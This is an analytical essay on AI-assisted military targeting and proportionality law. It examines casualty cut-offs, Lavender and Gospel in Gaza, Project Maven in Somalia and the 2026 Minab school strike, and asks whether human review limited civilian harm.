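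The cut-off then becomes a permission. US forces called theirs the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, meaning the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed more senior approval. Defense Daily reports that these values became common during the Obama administration's campaign in Iraq and Syria, in a process meant to consider urban density, the target's value and nearby buildings such as homes and mosques. Dorsey dates their introduction to 2011 but also mentions a reported threshold of thirty in Operation Iraqi Freedom, which began in 2003, so the practice seems to be older. Israeli forces reportedly used similar cut-offs in Gaza.

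Formally, a casualty cut-off determines who may approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. A strike expected to kill four civilians can be disproportionate if the target is a low-ranking courier, while one expected to kill 12 can be lawful if it stops a missile attack on a city. Graham (2018) defends the American cut-off values against the charge that they amount to a war crime. But he insists that commanders must not apply them presumptively or conclusively, so a low estimate must not settle whether a strike is lawful. Dorsey worries that it will, because an officer authorised to approve up to five deaths may stop asking whether a particular target justifies four.

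Cut-offs can also restrain force. Commanders have sometimes set them at zero, so that any expected civilian death required a senior decision, which is stricter than the law. An armed force's own records should show whether a given cut-off restrains strikes or permits them. If estimates cluster at 4 and 5 and few come out at 6 or 7, staff are probably understating them or splitting large attacks into smaller ones to avoid referral. If officers almost never refuse a strike below the cut-off, they may have stopped weighing those strikes. Defense Daily says the Pentagon removed the values from its doctrine in 2018. Removing a cut-off ends both the permission for strikes below it and the automatic referral of strikes above it.

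Dorsey's most important charge is that staff come to treat precautions as already taken. She treats proportionality as a final safeguard, for the harm that remains after planners have taken every feasible precaution. Once a file contains an acceptable estimate, staff may start weighing the expected harm against the military advantage without asking whether a smaller bomb or a later hour would save lives. Her reading of the law is well supported. According to the ICRC's report of an expert meeting on proportionality, incidental harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. Sari disputes much else in the law of targeting but also treats precautions as a separate duty, and suggests that reformers concentrate on it.

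It is less clear whether estimates crowd out precautions in practice, because planners need estimates to take precautions at all. The Tripoli planners could restrict the attack to the night only because someone had calculated both figures. A headquarters that runs the software once, to see whether a strike passes, uses it the way Dorsey fears. If it instead runs the software for three weapons and four times of day, and chooses the option with the fewest predicted deaths that still achieves the purpose, it is using the estimates as a precaution.

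### Damage tables before machine learning

Armed forces were doing most of this long before they had machine learning, as Dorsey's own history shows. In Vietnam, US officials used the Hamlet Evaluation System to score villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control, but subjective and manipulated data undermined it. Later, US planners estimated civilian harm with a program nicknamed Bugsplat and looked up likely numbers of civilians in a Population Density Reference Table. Gunneflo and Noll argue in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* that AI suits proportionality so well because both rest on cost-benefit analysis.

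This history shows that the problem predates AI. Without a learned model, an officer would often use a table of average densities, which contains no information about this particular basement. A system that had registered thirty phones arriving there at dusk would be an improvement, and Dorsey accepts that such tools could sometimes help protect civilians.

But a long-standing practice isn't necessarily harmless. If cut-offs anchored officers in 2015, software that gives them ten times as many estimates will anchor them ten times as often, with less time to recover. Officers can also question a table more easily than a learned model, which usually has no row showing the assumption behind an estimate. With a table, a planner can find the row, see that it assumes people are asleep at home, and object that the strike is at noon.

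The larger change would be software that also assesses whether the harm it estimates is excessive, a judgment the old tables left entirely to the commander. The systems that openly attempt this, such as Maathuis's, come from research. Maven is described as a targeting tool, but it may be closer to making this assessment than that suggests, because according to Air Force Times its AI model drafts a legal justification for each strike. This changes the lawyer's task, which then starts from a finished argument for the strike instead of a set of facts.

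### Forty strikes, each judged alone

Suppose the headquarters approves 40 strikes like the one on the commander's house. The expected total is 160 civilian deaths. If the uncertainties are independent, the actual total will probably fall between about 100 and 220. On average, eight of the strikes will each kill 11 or more people. The chance that no strike does is about one in 7,500, so an outcome that looked like bad luck in a single strike is almost certain to happen at least once in the campaign.

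None of the 40 attacks goes to the higher headquarters, because each is expected to kill four people. A single attack expected to kill 160 would have gone there. The cut-off limits how much harm an officer can approve in one decision, but not how many such decisions the officer makes.

Independence is also a generous assumption, because the same model produced all 40 estimates. If families are sheltering in half of the basements instead of a fifth, the true mean is about 7.4 deaths per strike and the expected total is 295. All 40 strikes should then have gone to the higher headquarters, but every display showed a 4. Forty analysts working separately would also make mistakes, but some would guess too high and others too low. A shared table has the same weakness as the model, so this danger also predates AI.

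A large death toll does not by itself make the campaign disproportionate, because forty strikes also bring forty military advantages. If each advantage was worth four deaths, and both deaths and advantages simply add up, the campaign is no less proportionate than each strike. Counting the total changes the verdict when the advantages overlap or the harms compound. Advantages overlap if, for example, the enemy replaces each dead courier within a day, so that the fortieth strike adds little to what the first achieved. Harms compound if early strikes fill the only hospital, so that people wounded in the fourth week die of injuries they would have survived in the first.

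Totals can mislead in an attacker's favour too. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) interprets a statement by Conricus, a former Israeli military spokesman, as support for the view that killing two civilians for every combatant was proportionate. That average could include strikes that killed thirty civilians for a minor target. JURIST allows that he may have meant proportionality in self-defence between states, which is a separate rule. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* warns against this kind of confusion, in which lawyers carry the concept from one body of law into another.

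### Does the law count the total?

The proportionality rule allows commanders to keep a running total of harm across attacks and to halt a campaign because of it. Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires this, because the rule applies to "an attack" and most have understood that to mean each attack separately.

In 2000, a trial chamber of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia suggested in the *Kupreškić* case that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might breach international law through their cumulative effect. Five months later, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor wrote that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely by accumulating. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the committee was discussing lawful attacks rather than doubtful ones, and because a state can breach the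 law without any individual having committed a crime. For the 40 strikes, much would therefore depend on whether each was clearly proportionate or only arguably so.

Some scholars want a broader rule. In *Strategic Proportionality* (2020), Lubell and Cohen argue that belligerents must keep weighing a war's overall harm against their strategic objectives, a duty they derive from general principles of law and from what states do. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, writing for Just Security, objects to treating civilian harm as a series of unconnected events and calls for an account of harm over time. Diamond and van Benthem describe her proposal as developing existing law rather than stating it. They also cite Lawrence Hill-Cawthorne, who argues that the law must take account of accumulated harm but concedes that the opposite view does not clearly contradict the law.

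Diamond and van Benthem look for a basis in existing law. The treaty requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, a wider term than attacks, and they argue that taking such care requires knowing what earlier operations have done to the population. They also argue that if earlier attacks, even lawful ones, have left people more vulnerable, more harm from the next attack is foreseeable and the attacker must count it. Their article concerns mental harm, but the reasoning applies equally when hospitals are already full. They admit that the duty of constant care leaves belligerents wide discretion, which may limit its practical effect.

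That second argument needs no new rule, because past harm must already count when it changes the expected effects of the next strike. If a strike that would have killed four people will now kill six because the hospital is full, the correct estimate is six, which exceeds the cut-off. The contested claim is that the 160 people already dead should weigh against the forty-first strike even if their deaths do not change its effects. Lubell and Cohen's proposal on this point is reasonable, but states have not clearly accepted it as law.

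A running total can also reveal errors in the estimates, whichever side of this argument is right. Dorsey recommends that armed forces measure the same kinds of harm before and after a strike and compare them. In the invented campaign, ten strikes are expected to kill about 40 people. If families are sheltering in half the basements, the first ten will kill about 74, a toll that would occur only about one time in 50 if the model were right. If someone was counting the dead, the headquarters could find its mistake with 30 strikes still to go.

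## Did human approval limit civilian harm in Gaza and Somalia?

People approved the strikes in both Gaza and Somalia, but outsiders have limited evidence for judging whether their approval limited civilian harm, because armed forces rarely publish their forecasts of civilian deaths beside the actual toll. The evidence consists of anonymous Israeli officers' accounts and the Israeli military's replies for Gaza, and counts of strikes and deaths from before and after the US military introduced Maven for Somalia.

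### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender marks people. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) were already using Gospel in May 2021, during a short conflict in Gaza that IDF representatives called "the first AI war". Nadibaidze and colleagues trace these systems to a long effort to produce more targets. In December 2022 Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, said that a new targeting division was finding as many targets in a month as the military used to find in a year.

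On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 250. The IDF said it attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza over the next 35 days. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) put the total above 22,000 by mid-December. The IDF said the AI system, Gospel, was helping it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

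Most public information about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. The officers are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts.

According to the officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned from data about known members and looked for similar people. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes such a system and gives examples of incriminating features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

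The army chose the rating above which a person was added to the list of potential targets. At its peak the list held 37,000 people. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's home. The officer could then mark the home for bombing.

### What reviewers checked

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred of the names Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Officers told +972 Magazine that the army then approved general use of the lists. From then on, staff didn't have to examine the underlying intelligence on a junior suspect or ask why the software had chosen him. They only had to check that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women. A senior officer, identified as B., said he spent 20 seconds on each name and had "zero added value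 as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The IDF rejected this picture in a written reply to the Guardian, which had received the same testimony.

| | Officers interviewed by +972 Magazine | The IDF's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that rates residents and marks suspected militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of approved targets |
| Review of each name | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target is male | An independent examination by an analyst |
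| Error rate | About 10% | No figure |
| Civilian deaths allowed | 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and over 100 for some commanders | An individual assessment for each target, and no strike if the expected harm is excessive |
| Bombs | Unguided bombs for junior militants | Mostly precision-guided munitions overall |

Much of the IDF's reply describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be accurate. But the IDF also said it had no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, identified as Colonel Yoav. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said the system had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads. He added that people make the final decisions.

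In B.'s account, the 20 seconds covered only the identity check, although critics often quote it as the time spent on a whole strike. Someone still had to examine the likely collateral damage afterward. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) discusses the view of two Israeli legal scholars, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, that fuller legal and intelligence review follows the software's output. Their view challenges the idea that approval took only seconds, but they describe the procedure rather than report testimony from other officers who spent longer on each name. A separate source, quoted by Middle East Eye and cited in The Conversation, said it was not feasible for humans to review every AI-generated target.

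The later steps may not have helped a man whom Lavender had marked by mistake. B. said the most common error occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. The new owner would pass the check for a male voice. The collateral damage estimate would then cover the people around him, but not whether he was a fighter. If B. is right, human review caught almost none of these errors, however long the later steps took.

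### The 10% error rate

The figure of 10% may be too low, because it applies only to the rating threshold and the definition of a militant that the army was using at the time of the check. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers "attacked at a lower threshold", which would normally add more people who had been wrongly marked. At times the army also used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Sample size is a smaller problem, since a check of 300 names would be accurate to within about three or four percentage points.

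Another source said the training data had included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A check that counted such people as Hamas would have marked their identification as correct, even if they were legally civilians.

Estimates of the number of bystanders could also be wrong. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the IDF was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Daily Sabah reports a New York Times finding that the military often used a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians. +972 Magazine reports that some strikes hit homes when the target was not inside, because officers had not checked his location in real time.

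### Bad software, absent checking or looser rules

Bad software, absent checking and looser rules could each explain a high civilian toll, and each would leave different traces in the military's files.

If the software was the main cause of civilian deaths, later identification of the dead would show many civilians whom Lavender had rated as likely militants. If people stopped checking, the logs would show that reviewers spent less time on each name and refused fewer names after the army approved Lavender's lists. If looser rules were the main cause, deaths per strike would rise and fall with the orders in force, and strikes on targets that analysts had found by hand would kill about as many bystanders as strikes on similar targets from Lavender. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the IDF used AI more for speed than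 for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully test the reported claims without access to the systems.

The public evidence is strongest for looser rules. A New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials found that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 Israel's military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike (Kingsley, 2024, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*). Officers could now target ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when they were alone outside, according to GMA Network's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*. Country News reports that the military also removed a limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could put at risk each day. To apply that limit, it must have kept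 a running total of expected harm.

The order came on the first day of the war, about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, so trust in the lists cannot have caused it. According to The Forward, the Israeli army told the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but maintained that it had followed the law. By contrast, the claim that officers hardly checked Lavender's names rests mostly on six anonymous witnesses, and the army denies it.

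B. also said that after the first week, the number of civilians officers could kill alongside a junior militant fell from 15 to five. This "made it really difficult for us to attack", because they could no longer bomb a house if the whole family was home. The army later raised the number again. B. is one witness and gave no count of cancelled strikes, but his account suggests that human limits did restrain force when commanders set them low enough. In the US campaign against Islamic State, the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, according to General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign.

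The rules probably mattered more than mistaken identity. Suppose an army bombs 1,000 homes to kill one marked man in each, five other people die in each home, and 10% of the marked men are civilians. The strikes kill 5,100 civilians: 5,000 bystanders and 100 wrongly marked men. A perfect identity check would stop 100 strikes and save 600 civilians, or 12% of the total. If the army instead kept its poor identity check but cut the average to one bystander killed per strike, perhaps by waiting until men left home, it would save 4,000, or 78%. The five bystanders are an assumption, and a much higher error rate would make the identity check more important.

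Command decisions also seem to partly explain why reviewers failed to check. The West Point cadets who accepted a wrong answer from an AI had been free to reject it, but the officers in Gaza say the army asked them to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order. Automation bias may have influenced the people who gave that instruction after a single sample gave good results, but it poorly describes the reviewers who followed it.

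The software may still have made killing easier for the people involved. B. said everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." He also trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. That is a reasonable argument for using software instead of a grieving analyst, but it doesn't justify leaving out a calmer second reviewer.

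Lavender's largest effect was probably to increase the number of targets. The officers said that in earlier wars the army kept a list of a few dozen senior militants to kill at home, and staff investigated each one at length. Permission to endanger 20 civilians for any junior fighter would have done less damage if analysts had still needed to find every fighter by hand. With the software, one officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* argues that responsibility lies with human choices. Most of this evidence supports that view because commanders chose the rules, although the software let them apply those rules to thousands of homes.

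The number of people who died this way is unclear, partly because the officers disagree about dates. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Others said general use of Lavender's lists began about two weeks into the war, and that the tracking of everyone on them began later.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The US military began using Maven at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, a date that *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. At this stage Maven mainly used computer vision, which detects people, vehicles and other objects in video. Its developers had first trained it on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts such as Iraq and Afghanistan.

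Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, published the investigation jointly with The Intercept on 18 November 2026. It compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The deaths per strike and the changes below are calculated from the summary of its figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
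|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times |

Shabibi (2026) concludes in the Intercept version of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

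Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the average toll per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. Maven could have contributed to both, since finding more targets was one of its purposes.

The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. Based on the reported proportions, about nine of the 64 earlier strikes and slightly more than 30 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in four. Deaths per strike is an even less reliable measure, because a few very deadly strikes can change it a great deal.

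### What else changed in Somalia

The rules for US strikes in Somalia changed before Maven arrived. The War Horse describes a directive, reported on 30 March 2017, in which President Trump declared parts of the country an "area of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reports that the directive removed the requirement that US forces be nearly certain a strike would not harm civilians. Strikes also needed less vetting by other government agencies, according to The Intercept (2019). The administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors, as Bot Mutiny notes.

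These changes could explain the whole increase without Maven. They also complicate the comparison, because about eight of the 24 months before Maven's arrival fell under the looser rules. Monthly figures would help separate the effects of the directive and Maven, since a jump in the spring of 2017, before Maven arrived, would point to the directive. If the jump came in early 2018, that would be more consistent with an effect of Maven, although commanders might also have taken months to make full use of their new freedom.

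The records of strikes may also have changed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. When Airwars published its own Somalia data in 2020, the data covered all US actions, including joint ground operations with Somali forces, according to Somaliland Current. Closer attention to later strikes could have uncovered deaths that earlier researchers would have missed.

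The totals also depend on which strikes researchers attribute to the United States. An archived Airwars summary gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The two minimums in the Maven comparison add up to 104 over just four years, so the comparison must include more alleged strikes or use more recent records. This would matter little if the same standard applied to both periods, but a change in standards could account for part of the increase.

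Official figures are not a reliable measure of civilian harm in Somalia. In the first half of 2019, US Africa Command tracked seven reports of strikes that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, yet it acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year. The Intercept (2020) reports that the command had admitted only two civilian casualties in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed near El Buur on 1 April 2018. The Pentagon's inquiry into that strike found that the forces involved had followed standard procedures, according to Sahan Journal. Human approval evidently did not protect those two people, even though the procedures worked as the military intended.

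Airwars' figures count against the claim that Maven's arrival reduced civilian deaths in Somalia, but they don't rule out that Maven made individual strikes safer. If the looser rules alone would have doubled deaths per strike, a rise of only a third could mean that Maven saved lives. Maven's mistakes could also have caused the rise. A before-and-after comparison can show that total harm grew, but it can't identify the cause when rules, strike numbers and reporting all change at about the same time.

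A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. It would also count the strikes that commanders canceled because of Maven's images, since those leave no casualties for an outside monitor to find. The US military has kept secret which strikes used Maven.

### The Barisha strike

One known case shows more clearly how Maven could add to civilian harm. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it.

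A man named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been in the vehicle, on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The fatal mistake was treating it as a threat, and the published account attributes the decision to attack to the commander. A more accurate detector would not have prevented that mistake. But without Maven, nobody might have noticed the vehicle, and the human error might not have happened. With more time or a closer look, the commander could also have used the same detection to recognize that civilians were driving past.

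The US military may not be able to count such cases even internally. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in a US airstrike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the case, a spokesperson replied that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes.

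## Why did human checks miss the school in Minab?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, but it had been a separate school for about a decade. We can examine human review more closely in this case than in Gaza or Somalia because reporters have traced one wrong database entry through most of the checks that should have caught it. Much of their information comes from anonymous officials, since the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

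### What hit the school

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis written soon after the attack, places the strike between about 10:00 and 10:45, with 170 to 264 pupils present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. After the first missile, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States fires in this war.

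Sources disagree about how many people died. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), but AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives the state media figure as 168 people in total, most of them children. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Airwars (2026) lists at least 157 killed, plus 95 wounded. These lower counts are probably more reliable because independent investigators reached them after months of work.

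The number of missiles is also uncertain. Just Security counts three, Airwars at least two and AP (2026) at least one.

### A label ten years out of date

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with data on foreign military sites, had labelled the building as part of the naval base. The label was once correct, but the DIA did not change it after the building was separated from the base. According to Just Security, the building was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The school painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated its walls in blue and pink.

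On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported the military inquiry's preliminary finding that officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report carried by KSL, described the strike as intended for a nearby IRGC facility. The UN mission concluded that the school building itself was the intended point of impact. Both accounts can be right, since the officers meant to hit the base and apparently believed that the school was one of its buildings.

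Dawn's *Minab school strike violated humanitarian law* reports Amnesty International's finding that guided weapons directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the compound. The missiles therefore went where people had aimed them, and more accurate ones would still have hit the school.

The wrong label would also have made any collateral damage estimate useless. If planners thought the building was an ordinary part of a base, the estimate would have shown few or no civilians, and the strike would easily have seemed proportionate. Unlike the planners in the Tripoli teaching example, they would have had no reason to wait for night. The strike came on a Saturday morning, at the start of the Iranian school week.

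The school's location beside a base explains little about this strike. A school next to a base is at risk from the blast of strikes on the base and from missiles that miss, but neither destroyed this one. Some commentators have asked why Iran kept a school there, and the introduction to *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) raises the same question. It is a fair question, because the law requires defenders to keep civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible. But any failure by Iran to do so would not have released the United States from its own duty to verify the target.

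### Why the checks did not find the error

Satellite images showed the change, though accounts differ on how obvious it was. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, on the news site Semafor, that officials missed "subtle changes" in the imagery. Just Security calls the painted walls and playground strong visual markers of a school. According to Hürriyet Daily News, an AP analysis also found features visible from the air that could have identified the site as civilian.

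The difference may come from what an analyst was trying to find out. An analyst checking a recent image to learn what the building is for might well notice a playground, but one who has to confirm that a base is still there will see walls and roofs in the expected places and stop looking. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt the target.

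Anyone with a reason to search could have found the school through public information, without satellites or spies. The school had been online for years, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

At least one US analyst had noticed and recorded that the site was a school, as a human check is meant to do, but the information never reached anyone who could remove the building from the target list. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, writes that the military missed the analyst's note, which was in a system that did not connect with the records planners were using. The DIA oversees both the old target database, MIDB, and its delayed replacement, MARS.

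The building should also have gone through validation more than once. Just Security says US doctrine requires current data and a review of intelligence from all sources, so targeting officers may not simply accept an existing label. Albergotti describes a target list that Central Command built over decades, with military lawyers scrutinizing it. Reviewers would normally check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they could ask for software to compare images pixel by pixel, but his sources did not know whether anyone had asked. They were mostly describing usual practice, so his account is better evidence of the normal procedure than of how this target was reviewed.

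These reviews gave less protection than their number suggests because they depended on the same database entry. Five independent reviewers who each catch half of the wrong targets would together miss only one in 32. But if all five rely on the same entry, an error in it gets past all of them. A lawyer can apply the law correctly and still approve the bombing of a school if the file lists the school as a naval base.

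### Ignored alerts and missing staff

CNN reported in July that officials had received warnings about the age of the intelligence. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old data, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The sources believed this had contributed directly to the strike. Common Dreams, describing the same CNN report, says the messages went to senior military officials and concerned the intelligence behind the target list.

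If this is correct, the officials overrode a warning from the software, which is not automation bias in the usual sense. They may still have trusted the list too much, and they may have had a practical reason for ignoring the alerts. If most of the old entries had an alert, officials could not have used the alerts to identify the school. They would have learned only that hundreds of entries needed work. The public accounts do not establish whether an alert appeared on the school's own entry or whether the warnings were about the list as a whole.

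If an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare old and new images of a building and search for it online, rechecking one building for each of the first day's 1,000 or so targets would take 250 hours. About 31 analysts could do that in one eight-hour shift. Targets often contain several buildings, as the Minab compound did. With ten buildings per target, the work would take 2,500 hours, or about 60 analysts for a working week.

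That is a large but possible task for a command preparing a war. The Patriot crews of 2003 had about a minute to decide whether an approaching object was about to kill them. Here the target was a fixed naval base, and the United States and Israel chose the date of their attack. Commanders may have feared losing surprise if they waited, but the shortage of time came largely from their own decisions about when to start and how many targets to hit at once.

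The Pentagon had also cut the staff who worked on civilian harm. In 2022, then defense secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan that placed civilian-harm specialists in the military's commands and created a centre to support them. Hürriyet Daily News mentions the later cuts to this staff, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on lethality over legality, as background to the strike. The specialists were supposed to ask where the civilians were, a separate question from whether a target was valid. In Minab, asking it might have led someone to look up the nearest schools.

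However, nobody has publicly identified anyone who lost their job and would otherwise have reviewed this target. The label was already wrong by 2016, and the specialists didn't correct it while they were still at work. They probably never had the capacity to recheck the whole list, so the job cuts are better evidence that protection weakened in general than that the cuts helped cause this strike.

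### What the investigations have found

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. CNN reported in July that commanders had not ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official said a separate inquiry had replaced it because the investigators needed to be independent of any agency involved in the strike. That argument is reasonable, since the wrong label came from the DIA, but one of CNN's sources said both reviews could have run at the same time.

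The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April. The official said further delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. According to CNN's sources, Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the interviews had revealed, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. If so, people working from the same target list could not learn how the error had passed through it.

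Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with a US missile. By late October, the Pentagon had not published the findings.

In September, the UN mission reported that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, says the mission blamed a reckless failure to verify the target, but thinks its report could have made the case more convincingly. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, which are not legally binding.

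The mission also accused the United States of a war crime in Lamerd, where a missile that scatters tungsten pellets killed 22 civilians on the same day. The alleged fault there was choosing such a weapon for a residential area. Central Command denies responsibility for that strike.

Lawyers disagree more about whether the Minab strike was a crime than about whether it broke the law. The United States has not joined the 1977 treaty that requires attackers to verify targets, but customary law binds it to the same duty. Just Security and Human Rights Watch (2026) argue that relying on data years out of date is hard to reconcile with this duty when the target is a fixed building and public images show what it has become. The United States could answer that it judges attacks by what commanders believed in good faith, but that belief also has to be reasonable.

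A war crime requires more than carelessness. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must generally prove intent and knowledge. Just Security concludes that an error from an old database falls well short of that standard. However, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the *Galić* case that an attack on civilians can be wilful if the attacker acted recklessly, but not if the attacker was only negligent. The UN mission's charge is much easier to defend under the *Galić* standard.

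"Indiscriminate" is still an awkward word for precise missiles that hit the building their users had chosen. The treaty's definition includes attacks "not directed at a specific military objective", and the school was not a military objective. But the definition can also be read to cover only attackers who fire without choosing a military target, and these officers apparently thought they had chosen one.

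CNN's report about the alerts could decide the matter. An official who never learned that the data was old may have been negligent, while one who knew that this particular entry was unreliable and approved the strike without checking it consciously risked the lives of whoever was inside. An official who received only a general warning about the list would fall somewhere in between. Before CNN's report, Just Security noted that a case against commanders would probably need evidence that someone had specifically warned them of the wrong label.

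A court-martial for dereliction of duty would have a lower threshold, since US military law allows conviction for negligence. Prosecutors would still have to connect the failure to a particular person, which is difficult when the DIA, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all had a chance to catch the error. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026), by Amann and Dannenbaum, examines whether the evidence establishes a violation of humanitarian law, and their *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026) examines US accountability.

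### Did Maven create the error or pass it on?

Critics began blaming AI within days. Defense One (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that AI tools were helping to "pick targets" and plan missions in Iran. The Post's sources did not say that an AI tool had picked the school.

Albergotti's article, published on 18 March, gave the opposite account. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that humans were to blame, because analysts had failed to notice or record the changes. They said the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base was a fixed site that people had put on a list in advance. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since it can take in far more information than the existing human-led process.

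That last argument is weaker than the rest. Software can search a great deal of information, but that helps only if someone gives it access to the right sources and instructs it to search them. A program that relies on the DIA's database will repeat the DIA's error.

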